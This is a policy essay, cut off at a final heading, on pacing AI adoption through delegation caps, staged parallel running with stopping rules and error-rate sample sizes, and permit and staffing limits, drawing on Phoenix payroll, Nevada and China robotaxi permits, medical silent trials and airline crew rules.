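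The freeze had divided drivers because only some of them benefited from scarcity. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents app-based drivers, opposed the lawsuit. On the other side, one driver quoted in Gothamist's *Why Teslas are suddenly dominating NYC Ubers and Lyfts* (2024) said his daily income fell from $600 to $300 after the new licences came in. His experience may not have been typical, since average gross earnings on the large apps stayed between $1,000 and $1,300 a week, but people who expect losses like his will fight to keep a cap.

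### Comparing the designs in practice

The last column of the table assumes that the regulator can run a credible test.

| | Ceiling | Speed limit | Capacity-tested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | The share on one date | The share on two dates, counted the same way | The share and the quality of oversight |
| Likely gaming | Using the allowed share for the riskiest work | Saving up unused increases for one big jump | Training for the test and neglecting everything else |
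| Rush before the start date | Severe if existing delegation is exempt | Moderate, because a higher starting share saves time | Moderate, unless the starting share also needs a test |
| Firms that gain | Existing permit holders, if the cap covers a whole sector | Early adopters | Firms with good controls |
| Pressure to relax | Builds up as AI improves | Returns every year, but is weaker | Falls on whoever sets and marks the test |

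Compliance with a speed limit is hard to measure because random errors in each year's figure can add up. If an institution undercounts its AI decisions by the same amount every year, the error cancels out when the change is calculated. But if each year's figure could be 3 points too high or too low at random, the measured change could be wrong by as much as 6 points, which is more than half of a 10-point allowance.

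If an office could carry unused allowance forward, it could stay at 20% for four years and then jump to 60% overnight, leaving nobody time to spot problems. A regulator can prevent this by making unused allowance expire at the end of each year.

An office that hurries from 20% to 40% before a speed limit starts will reach 60% two years sooner than one that waits. The Federal Reserve avoided this problem by basing the limit it announced in February on the previous December's assets. A legislature that spends two years debating a bill could do the same by writing a past baseline date into the first draft.

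New York's taxi licences gained scarcity value because the city limited the total number of vehicles and let holders rent the licences out. A 60% ceiling that applied separately to each institution would create no permit to rent or sell. Freezing every institution at its current share would be less fair, since a bank at 80% would keep its advantage over a rival at 20%. If a regulator wants a sector-wide cap, as it might for robotaxi fleets, it could auction permits that expire after a few years and forbid holders to lease them. The public would then collect the scarcity value, and permit holders would have less of it to defend.

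Emergencies make any limit harder to hold. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve stopped counting loans from two pandemic relief programmes towards Wells Fargo's cap. Dodd Frank Update reports that the exemption would last only as long as the programmes did. A benefits office would face the same pressure to relax its limit on AI in a recession, when claims surge and AI could clear the backlog. A regulator could decide in advance which claims would be exempt and for how long. Regulators can also face pressure to keep a limit that has outlived its purpose, and New York's 12-month freeze suggests that a planned end date may not be enough to resist it.

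A capacity test gives an institution that wants more AI a reason to invest in the people who check it, which neither a plain ceiling nor a plain speed limit does. It is also harder for the regulator, who needs staff able to run the test and must be willing to fail a large institution. The test would have to check both that reviewers are competent and that they have time to read what they approve. Publishing the pass mark and the results would help outsiders judge whether the institution is slow or the regulator is unreasonable, which Wells Fargo's investors and critics could not do.

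For the benefits office, a sensible combination would be a speed limit of 10 percentage points a year until delegation reaches 60%, with further increases allowed only after the office passes a test. Up to 60%, the office would still have a substantial human workforce and would mainly need time to find faults. Above 60%, each increase would remove a larger share of the practice caseworkers still get, so the office should have to show that they could still take the work back.

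## Running the old and new processes side by side before switching

A speed limit of 10 percentage points a year restricts how many claims the benefits office may hand over to the AI, but it does not show whether the AI is fit to decide any of them. To find out, the office can start with a shadow deployment, in which the AI's answers have no effect. It can then move to parallel running, in which it uses both processes on the same claims for a time and compares the results, with either the caseworkers or the AI in charge.

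### Five stages

The thresholds here are illustrative, and a serious error means one that wrongly leaves a claimant without money.

| Stage | Whose decision counts | What the office compares | Who settles disagreements | What stops the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow deployment | The caseworkers', who never see the AI's answers | Both answers, for each type of claim | A separate review team, afterwards | A serious AI error in 3,000 claims |
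| 2. Parallel running, caseworkers in charge | The caseworkers', recorded before they see the AI's answer | Both answers, before the letter goes out | A senior caseworker who doesn't know which answer is the AI's | A serious AI error, or caseworkers abandoning correct decisions to match the AI |
| 3. Parallel running, AI in charge | The AI's, for a random tenth of claims | Both answers, plus appeals and hardship in the two groups of claimants | A senior caseworker, who can reverse the AI within days | A serious error, or worse outcomes in the AI's group |
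| 4. Partial switch | The AI's, for a share that grows in steps | A random sample of AI decisions that caseworkers decide again | A reviewer outside the project | Too many errors in the sample, or signs that outsiders are gaming the AI |
| 5. Full switch | The AI's, for every claim the limit allows | A smaller permanent sample | The same outside reviewer | A bad sample sends the office back to stage 4 |

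*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a shorter version for language models, with a shadow deployment for high-risk uses and, where the output influences what users do, a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance. Regulators of driverless cars also issue permits in stages.

Whoever settles disagreements between the AI and the caseworkers should check both answers against the rules, because caseworkers make mistakes too. If they get 2% of claims wrong, a perfect AI would disagree with them on about 60 claims in 3,000. Both can also give the same wrong answer, since an AI trained on past decisions may have learned the caseworkers' mistakes.

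### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the office will tolerate a serious error in at most one claim in 1,000. A system that errs at exactly that rate has a 0.999 chance of avoiding a serious error on any one claim, and a 0.999^*n* chance of avoiding one on *n* claims in a row. That chance falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

After about 3,000 consecutive claims without a serious error, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. The number of claims needed is roughly 3 divided by the highest tolerable rate.

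| Highest tolerable rate | Claims needed without an error | Time for that many to arrive | Work to decide them by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day | 4 months for one caseworker |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 11 days | 3 years for one caseworker |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 months | 30 years for one caseworker |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years | 300 years for one caseworker |

Short trials are therefore a poor way to detect rare harms. A system that makes a serious error in one claim in 1,000 has a 61% chance of making none in a 500-claim pilot. The office might take that clean record as proof of safety, even though it is the most likely result for a system whose error rate is at the limit of what the office will tolerate.

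Good systems will also often fail this test. A system that errs once in 2,000 claims, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error. The office could instead allow one error in about 4,750 claims, as long as it decides this before starting. If it ran 3,000 claims and extended the trial to 4,750 only after seeing one error, a system with the maximum allowed error rate would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

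These figures assume reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch half, the office needs 6,000 claims. The trial also has to resemble the office's future work, and 3,000 claims from 11 days in June won't include the annual change in benefit rates. If 5% of claimants have part-time earnings, the trial contains only 150 of their claims, and a clean record on 150 claims rules out only error rates above 2%. After an update to the AI, the office should repeat at least part of the trial, because the earlier claims tested a different system.

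### Silent trials in medicine

Medical researchers call a shadow deployment a silent trial. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that needs surgery. On images held back from its training, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients between August and December 2020, it scored 0.50. It classified all 523 kidneys, from 150 patients, as obstructed, but only 136 were.

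The main cause of the low score was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG images but was now receiving PNGs, and converting them raised the score to 0.85. The researchers had first suspected the mix of patients, who were younger than those in the training data, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected raised the score only to 0.51. A retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys. The format mismatch would have made the model useless in the clinic, and the team found it without affecting any child's care.

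Even the second trial was too small to reveal much about rare misses. It included 75 obstructed kidneys, and the model caught 97% of them, with a margin of error extending down to 93%. Kwong and colleagues report that it caught 100% of the obstructions in girls, but there were only six. A model that misses 39% of obstructions in girls would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

*STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. That review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, notes that there are no formal guidelines for these evaluations. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variations in how researchers run them and what they measure. Collecting cases can also take a long time. *Clinically-applicable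 prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, that covered 1,052 admissions. Even if no serious errors occurred in that many cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in 350.

### What shadow deployment can't show

People can't be influenced by AI output they don't see. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team hid the AI's output from radiologists, which removed the risk that they would trust it too much but also meant the team couldn't measure that risk. At the benefits office, the second stage is the first chance to see whether caseworkers defer to the AI.

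Shadow deployment also can't show how the AI's decisions affect claimants, who never receive them. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should judge medical AI by whether patients do better, which requires a prospective trial, ideally randomised. That is why the office chooses the tenth of claims in stage 3 at random. If it gave the AI the easiest tenth, there might be fewer appeals only because the claims were easier.

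Outsiders can't manipulate the AI during the side-by-side run because they never see its answers. Once its decisions count, a dishonest claims agent can submit slightly different applications and learn which wording gets approved. The sample-size calculation doesn't cover this, because it assumes errors are accidents that occur at a steady rate. Someone who discovers what triggers a one-in-1,000 error can trigger it every time. The partial switch therefore has to last long enough for people to try to manipulate the AI, and the office has no formula for how long that is.

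### Canada's Phoenix payroll

In 2016 the Canadian government replaced its 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix, which was ordinary payroll software, not AI. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected to save about C$70 million a year, largely by replacing some 1,200 pay adviser positions with 550 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

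Many experienced advisers didn't move to Miramichi. By July 2015, with the old software still running, each adviser there could handle about 150 employees' files, down from 184 before the reorganisation. The plan had assumed 200, rising to 400 once Phoenix arrived.

The department in charge had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to pay people. Executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and they couldn't reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. They should have stopped the launch because of those defects. In February 2016 the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system in parallel. The executives didn't consider that advice before launching Phoenix in 34 departments on 24 February and in the other 67 on 21 April.

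Those eight weeks were too short to learn from the first group, because the department took four months to recognise that it had serious pay problems, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems*. About 30% of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April 2016, and 51% did a year later. An official cited in GPA's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation* said that fixing the problems had cost more than C$5 billion by mid-2025.

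The government had also made it hard to delay the switch. In January 2016 officials warned senior colleagues that if they delayed Phoenix, they would lack the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. The government had already cut the staff, expecting savings that Phoenix had not yet delivered. Ten years later, advisers still processed by hand 79,000 of the 104,000 transactions completed in a month, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

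A parallel run might not have saved Phoenix. The executives already knew about serious defects, and they had removed or postponed more than 100 important functions to stay within budget. Only they reported on the project to the department's most senior official, and they approved the outside reviewer's list of interviewees. The results of a parallel run would have gone to the same executives. A stopping rule works only if someone outside the project sees the results and has the power to halt the project.

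### The replacement for Phoenix

Canada is now moving to a system called Dayforce and is testing it more carefully. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes a first round of tests, begun in November 2025, that calculates pay in both systems for the same employees and pay periods and compares the gross and net amounts. The government scheduled a second round, with more employees, for April to June 2026. It plans to move three organisations to Dayforce in 2027. The strategy promises a comparison over several pay periods before each launch, and plans for returning to the old system.

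This is parallel running with the old process in charge, but the government's progress report doesn't give a match rate or a pass mark. In an earlier trial, the Government of Canada's *Next Generation Human Resources and Pay Final Findings Report* called the differences between the two systems "explainable", but they could still have been large or harmful. Phoenix is also an imperfect standard. Its pay was about 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted more than 233,000 overdue pay transactions in September 2025. If a promotion is missing from both systems, both will produce the same wrong salary.

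In January 2026 Public Services and Procurement Canada cut about three years from the schedule, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of operating two systems for so long. It acknowledges that a compressed schedule also risks exceeding time and cost estimates. Shortening the overlap may be reasonable if each group of departments still has to pass the same tests before it moves, but shortening the tests as well would be a mistake.

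### What the overlap costs

During stages 1 to 3, the benefits office pays for the AI and still needs all 100 caseworkers. If the AI disagrees with them on 5% of claims, and settling a disagreement takes as long as deciding a claim, the office needs five more caseworkers. The first savings come at stage 4, so managers have a reason to hurry. The office can resist that pressure by setting aside money for the whole overlap before it starts and keeping every caseworker's post until the AI has passed the partial switch.

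Overwork can spoil the comparison. Miramichi's advisers complained of excessive workload and stress even before Phoenix arrived. In stage 3, caseworkers who know that the AI's answer will take effect have little reason to think hard about their own, and tired people may simply agree with the AI. The office should hide the AI's answer from caseworkers until they have recorded a decision, and shouldn't tell them which claims belong to the AI's tenth.

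### When to keep the old process

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has kept its traditional physics-based system running while adopting AI forecasting. Its first operational AI system went live in February 2025, and in July it added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts that runs alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). The AI ensemble beats leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, according to an ECMWF (2025) newsletter.

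The AI still needs the older, physics-based system. Every six hours, it starts from that system's picture of the current weather, which combines a previous short-term forecast with around 60 million observations, according to ECMWF. ECMWF's 2026 version of the AI ensemble still relies on this picture. The older system also works on a finer grid, at 9 kilometres compared with about 31 kilometres for the first AI ensemble. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the first AI system predicted a once-in-a-century snowfall on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead but struggled with small-scale extremes. ECMWF has since upgraded both systems together, so it is still investing in the old one.

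ECMWF can compare its forecasts unusually well because it can resolve most disagreements between them within days by checking the observed weather. It is also comparing two computer systems, so its experience provides little evidence about keeping a human workforce.

An institution should keep the old process permanently if the new one depends on it for data, if it still handles some important cases better, or if the worst errors are too rare for any affordable trial to detect. ECMWF's old process meets the first two conditions. Phoenix will probably meet none of them once Dayforce has proved reliable, and Phoenix's supplier could stop supporting it as early as 2036.

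The benefits office meets the first condition in part. If its AI learned from caseworkers' past decisions, those decisions become out of date when the law changes, and someone has to decide new claims correctly before the office can test the AI on them. The office could have people decide a random 3,000 claims a year without seeing the AI's answer. That would take three caseworkers and would also check each year whether serious errors remained below one in 1,000. But three people couldn't handle 100,000 claims in an outage, so the office would still need a larger reserve and regular drills.

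## Issuing permits in stages: robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis are the clearest working example of using permits to control how fast AI is adopted. Software takes over a whole human job, driving, and in many places a company can't carry passengers until a regulator has decided how many cars it may use and where. The regulator can then relax those limits as it gains confidence in the cars.

### What a permit can limit

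| What the regulator limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of vehicles | Nevada allowed Tesla 10 cars, then 5,000 |
| Area | Tesla's first ten cars had to stay in the Las Vegas Strip corridor |
| Road type and speed | Nevada kept those cars off roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and California barred Waymo from freeways |
| Hours | In 2022 California let Cruise sell driverless rides in San Francisco only between 10 pm and 6 am |
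| Passengers | Amazon's Zoox could at first carry passengers in Las Vegas only for free |
| Vehicles per remote supervisor | China allows at most three |

A cap on fleet size restricts how many cars a single fault can affect. Limits on area, roads and hours keep the cars out of situations they may handle badly. Regulators often combine these limits. Zoox, for example, had an interim limit of 65 cars as well as the ban on fares, according to EVXL's *Tesla Asks Nevada for 5,000 Robotaxis* (2026). Only the last limit in the table requires a company to employ more people as its fleet grows.

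### Nevada's jump from 10 cars to 5,000

In June 2026 Tesla applied to run up to 5,000 driverless cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during its first 12 months there. The company also wanted to serve two airports, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026). At the time, Tesla had roughly 20 cars carrying passengers without a safety driver, all in Texas.

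Tesla also asked to start a small service while the Authority considered the full application. One commissioner agreed in an order on 25 June, and the interim permit followed on 27 July. Both documents are in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). Tesla had to keep to the Strip, tell passengers that the car was driverless, and report any accident, data interruption or stranded car within five working days. The June order allowed ten cars in passenger service at a time, so Tesla could have rotated cars from a larger fleet. The July permit prevented this by limiting the fleet itself to ten.

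The permit also required "appropriate human supervision" under the standards of SAE, an engineering society. This condition may have required very little, because Tesla describes its system as Level 4 on SAE's scale of automation, and a Level 4 system by definition needs no person ready to take over. The permit set no minimum number of supervisors. Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, nevertheless treats the condition as one of the stricter ones.

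The ten-car limit was the regulator's response to the smaller, interim request, although Fortune (2026) presented it as the response to the request for 5,000. On 20 August, 24 days after issuing the interim permit, the commissioners unanimously approved all 5,000 cars. They also approved 1,000 each for Waymo and for Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber, as the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) announced the next day. All three companies got the number they had asked for. For comparison, Waymo had 3,067 robotaxis nationwide in December 2025, according to SelfDrivingCars360.

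The order prepared for the vote on Tesla gives no safety evidence for the change. Its 13 findings cover the dates of filings, the objections, the Authority's jurisdiction and Tesla's promise to submit its fares and app for review. None mentions a crash rate, miles driven or anything learned from the ten cars. The commissioners may have heard something reassuring during their four-hour session, but they had little legal authority to act on any safety evidence.

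Chairman Vaughn Hartung had explained why on 28 July, when taxi companies tried to join Waymo's case. Nevada law requires the Authority to issue a permit within 30 days once an application is complete and the applicant meets the requirements. The taxi companies cited Waymo cars that became disabled in heavy traffic during a 4 July event in San Francisco, a recall after cars entered closed highway construction zones, and a federal inquiry into interference with emergency crews. Hartung ruled that past safety performance is not a criterion for a first permit, so these incidents could not count against the application even if they had all happened as described.

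The Authority was no more receptive to evidence in Tesla's case. The taxi companies pointed to an open federal investigation into whether Tesla's software detects when glare or fog obscures its cameras' view. Robert McGaha, a member of the public, asked the Authority to obtain the fleet's total miles, crash rate and record of human interventions before deciding. Those figures would have been a reasonable basis for raising the limit.

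The new limit may not slow Tesla down. A Tesla engineer told the commissioners that the company would be "extremely happy" to reach about 2,500 cars within a year (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis*).

### How much ten cars could have shown

Even if Nevada had wanted to learn from the interim stage, it could have learned little about safety from ten cars in 24 days. Suppose, for illustration, that each car drives 150 miles a day and that human drivers on the same streets have four injury crashes per million miles. The ten cars would cover 36,000 miles. Human drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of an injury crash over that distance, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the cars were safe.

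The regulator would need to see about 750,000 miles without an injury crash to be 95% confident that the cars' rate is below four injury crashes per million miles. This is the same calculation as for the benefits office's trial, with miles in place of claims.

| Cars on the road | Miles a day | Time to drive 750,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 500 days |
| 100 | 15,000 | 50 days |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 5 days |
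| 5,000 | 750,000 | 1 day |

Nevada skipped the most useful stage, a fleet of a hundred cars. That fleet could have produced meaningful evidence in less than two months, and a fault could have affected at most 100 vehicles instead of 5,000. Ten cars are enough to check that the app works, that passengers can get out and that the police know whom to call, but those checks don't justify making the fleet 500 times as large.

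As in the office's trial, a good system can easily fail this test. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have about a 42% chance of at least one injury crash in 750,000 miles. The regulator should therefore also look at near misses and minor collisions, which happen often enough to reveal a problem sooner.

### When a whole fleet stops

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to Baidu, a Chinese technology company, stopped in Wuhan. China froze new permits nationwide in April and later resumed licensing. Such a freeze prevents fleets from growing but doesn't make cars already in service, like those that stopped in Wuhan, any safer.

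China also limits how few remote supervisors a company can have for its robotaxis. Trial guidelines that its transport ministry issued in December 2023 let companies replace the person on board a fully driverless taxi with a remote supervisor if the city government agrees. The company must have at least one remote supervisor for every three cars.

Suppose every car in a fleet needs help at the same moment and each takes a supervisor five minutes. With three cars per supervisor, the last car gets moving after 15 minutes. With 20, it takes an hour and 40 minutes, and with 40, more than three hours. These times are the same for a fleet of 60 or 6,000, because the number of supervisors grows with the number of cars. Limiting the ratio of cars to supervisors therefore limits the wait. A fixed limit on fleet size doesn't, since the company could stay under it and still cut supervisors.

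A similar queue formed in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. Waymo said afterwards that so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. There were too few staff to answer every request promptly.

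If the cars lose their connection, no ratio of supervisors to cars is enough, because someone has to go to each car. Suppose the company and the city together have 20 recovery crews, and each crew can move three cars an hour.

| Cars stopped | Time to clear them all | Total time that cars spend blocking the road |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 83 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 8,300 hours |
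| 5,000 | 3½ days | 208,000 hours |

Fifty times as many cars cause 2,500 times as much obstruction, because there are more of them and each waits longer for a crew. This is a worst case, since many stopped cars would restart without a crew. But the calculation suggests a better way to set a fleet limit than accepting the applicant's number. If a city can tolerate stranded cars for two hours, 20 crews can support a fleet of 120. A company that wants a larger fleet can pay for more crews, or show in a drill that it can restart most of its cars remotely.

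### Limits in California, Washington and London

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left its permission for other roads in place. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets. It reported no collisions or injuries. Incidents involving closed construction zones were among those that Nevada's chairman had ruled irrelevant less than four months earlier.

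In a case like this, restricting the cars by road type has an advantage over shrinking the fleet. Halving the number of Waymo cars would have halved their exposure to construction closures, but it would also have halved the number of rides on streets where nobody had found the same problem. The freeway ban removes the exposure, though passengers lose a faster route. The regulator has to know where the fault occurs, so a road restriction would not help with a fault that could appear anywhere.

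A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet national safety standards, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, can apply to the federal government for an exemption, but it may sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12-month period. This cap limits how fast such vehicles can spread. Bills in Congress would raise it. An earlier bill, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017, would have set the cap at 25,000 a year at first and later raised it to 100,000, but it never became law.

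The limit of 2,500 still applied in late 2026, though it has little effect on fleets built from ordinary cars. Under this rule, a company can put any number of robotaxis on the road as long as each has the controls a human driver would need. Tesla plans to start in Las Vegas with its Model Y, according to Alvarez, and later move to the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The rule protects vehicle standards and was not meant to measure whether anyone can oversee the software.

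In October 2026 a committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, called for cities to be able to limit the size of robotaxi fleets. The committee can't create that power itself. London already has some influence over whether a service starts, because Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the local taxi licensing authority's consent before a taxi-like service can get a permit. The power to limit fleets would also give the city a say in how large the service becomes.

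### What a fleet limit costs in injuries

The strongest objection to all these limits is that robotaxis may be much safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. At the illustrative human rate of four per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,080 such crashes over that distance and Waymo about 190.

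On those numbers, every million miles that Waymo drives in place of a person prevents about 3.3 injury crashes. A car that drives 150 miles a day covers about 55,000 miles a year, so keeping 1,000 such cars off the road for a year would lead to about 180 more injury crashes.

This estimate depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace. Some of their miles are empty trips between passengers, and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. If only half the miles replace human driving, the limit leads to about 70 extra injury crashes instead of 180. If fewer than 18% do, the robotaxis add more crashes than they prevent.

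The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo evaluated its own cars, and the result can change depending on which human drivers they are compared with. Most of the miles were on the kinds of street where Waymo chose to operate, so the comparison is weaker evidence about freeways. The total distance is also still short for measuring death rates. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

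We can't judge how safe Tesla's cars are from Waymo's record. McGaha's protest in Nevada cited an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as the average human driver. That estimate is based on only 14 crashes, and it may compare minor bumps involving Tesla's cars with the more serious crashes that human drivers report. But if it is even roughly right, limiting Tesla's fleet prevents crashes. A national debate about whether robotaxis are safe is therefore a poor guide to how many cars any one company should have.

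Limits at the very start do little harm. If the ten-car limit kept ten more Tesla cars out of Las Vegas for 24 days, and those cars were as safe as Waymo's, the delay led to about a tenth of one additional injury crash. The harm becomes serious when a company with a good record has thousands of cars ready and can't use them.

### The risk of a shared fault

A fleet's cars share software, so they can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Even a record of 270 million miles may not include the worst failure of this kind.

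The risk of a fault that affects every car doesn't automatically justify a limit. Suppose the chance of such a fault is 10% each year. If each car avoids 0.18 injury crashes a year, the fault would have to cause 1.8 injury crashes per car to cancel the benefit, or 1,800 in a fleet of 1,000. The company would probably notice and stop the fleet long before then. And if benefit and harm both grow in proportion to fleet size, a fleet of 5,000 has the same expected net benefit per car as a fleet of ten.

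A limit on fleet size needs one of two further reasons. The first is that harm grows faster than the fleet, as it does when there are more stranded cars than crews can move and ambulances can't get through. The second is that nobody yet knows how safe the cars are, and a smaller fleet limits the harm while people find out. Waymo's long record weakens the second reason in its own case, at least on city streets, but not the first, because a car that drives safely can still lose its connection and get stranded.

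### Whether the limits preserved oversight

Nevada's ten-car limit mostly slowed growth, and only for eight weeks. It was not tied to a test, so raising it gave the public no evidence about whether the cars were safe or whether anyone could manage a larger fleet. The 5,000-car limit comes from Tesla's application, and neither limit was based on an estimate of how many vehicles the Authority could inspect or the city could recover.

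Other terms in the permits are more useful protections than the limits on the number of cars. Companies must report crashes, keep maintenance records, give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact and get approval before they change where or how the cars operate. The Authority can suspend or revoke a permit. Even without limits on the number of cars, these terms would preserve some of the information and authority that oversight needs, though they don't guarantee enough people to act on the reports.

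Outsiders also can't easily check whether Tesla has enough staff. The company asked the Authority to keep parts of its application secret permanently, including material on staff training and its expansion plan. A commissioner reviewed the redactions in private and approved them. The association of limousine operators appealed, arguing that the redactions also covered remote support. Outsiders would need that information to know how many people watch the cars.

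A city that adopts robotaxis may also not be able to go back to human drivers. Taxi companies say Clark County has about 3,530 licensed taxis, about half the 7,000 robotaxis that the Authority approved in August. If robotaxis drove most taxis out of business, grounding the robotaxis would leave many people without a ride. The Authority can't restrict the fleets for this reason, because state law forbids it from applying taxi rules to robotaxi companies.

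For now, a city can easily go back to human drivers. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, then one of San Francisco's two main robotaxi companies, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's driverless cars came off the road at once, and people could still take a taxi, an Uber or a Lyft. Most adults can drive and many own a car, so a city could rebuild its workforce of drivers much faster than the benefits office could train caseworkers. But drivers who have sold their cars and found other work won't return immediately, and a regulator that waits until a city depends on robotaxis will find it much harder to take them off the road.

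China's ratio comes closest to protecting oversight capacity, because a company can't add cars without adding supervisors. But it applies the same limit to every system, and three cars per supervisor may be too many for a new system in heavy traffic and wastefully few for one that needs help once a week. A regulator could start at three and allow more after a company has shown, in an unannounced drill with a large part of its fleet stopped, that its staff can get every car moving within a set time. This would tie increases to whether staff can keep up, which Nevada did not check.

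## Setting a minimum human crew: aviation, rail and nuclear plants

China's requirement of one remote supervisor for every three robotaxis is one kind of minimum staffing rule. Regulators of aircraft, trains and nuclear plants have dealt for far longer with such rules, and with requests to relax them as automation improves.

An inspector can check a minimum staffing level more easily than a cap on delegated decisions. A staff list and proof of qualifications are enough to show whether the benefits office employs 20 qualified caseworkers. To check whether it delegates more than 60% of its claims, the inspector needs an agreed definition of a decision, a complete log, and a rule for claims where a caseworker copied the AI. The office could also change that percentage by splitting one decision into six, which wouldn't affect the number of caseworkers.

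A minimum crew rule guarantees only that people are present. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while using their laptops, even though the flight met the two-pilot rule throughout. A fixed minimum also doesn't rise with the workload. If the minimum were 20 caseworkers, 20 would be enough to comply whether the AI decided 100,000 claims a year or a million.

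### Why airliners have two pilots

American and European rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Many older jets also carried a flight engineer. When manufacturers designed aircraft that two people could fly, the main American pilots' union objected. A presidential task force examined the dispute and concluded in 1981 that a third crew member would not make the new aircraft safer. Airlines have flown with two pilots since, and accident rates have fallen substantially.

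Two proposals would reduce the crew again. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess both. According to EASA, the aim was a level of safety "at least equivalent" to that of current crews. The researchers developed a risk assessment framework for extended minimum crew operations and used it to investigate specific hazards and possible remedies. They did only a preliminary analysis of single-pilot operations.

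The table shows what a second pilot contributes against four of the hazards, and what would have to replace that contribution.

| Hazard | What a second pilot does | What a lone pilot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | Takes over and lands | A system that notices the problem and keeps the aircraft safe |
| Fatigue | Talks to a colleague who is getting drowsy, and shares the work | Monitoring that detects drowsiness early enough to act |
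| Workload | Handles the radio and checklists while the other pilot flies | Automation that takes on tasks when the pilot is busiest |
| Missing cross-check | Notices a wrong altitude or a misheard instruction | An independent check on what the pilot enters |

Incapacitation shows how much a second pilot can be worth. Aviation doctors have long used a "1% rule", under which a pilot who flies with a colleague may have up to a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year. That is about one chance in a million per hour. Roughly a tenth of a flight is critical enough for a sudden collapse to threaten the aircraft, and the rule assumes that the other pilot fails to recover about one time in a hundred. The risk of an accident is therefore

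1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion per hour.

If a lone pilot collapsed and nobody could take over, the result would nearly always be an accident, and the risk of such an accident would be about one in a million per hour. To be as safe as two pilots, an automatic system would have to save the aircraft in 999 of 1,000 such cases. Using one pilot only during cruise is less demanding because a second pilot is on board, but that pilot may be asleep when the emergency starts.

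The researchers concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" between one-pilot and two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). They did not measure how many more accidents one-pilot flights would have. The finding keeps the second pilot in place because anyone who wants to remove one has to show that flying with one pilot is as safe.

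EASA then paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants in place first, including systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), EASA considers having only one pilot for an entire flight "not foreseeable in the next decade". *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still working on automation in September 2026 and was moving towards specific requirements for AI in cockpits.

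### When a regulator restored a floor

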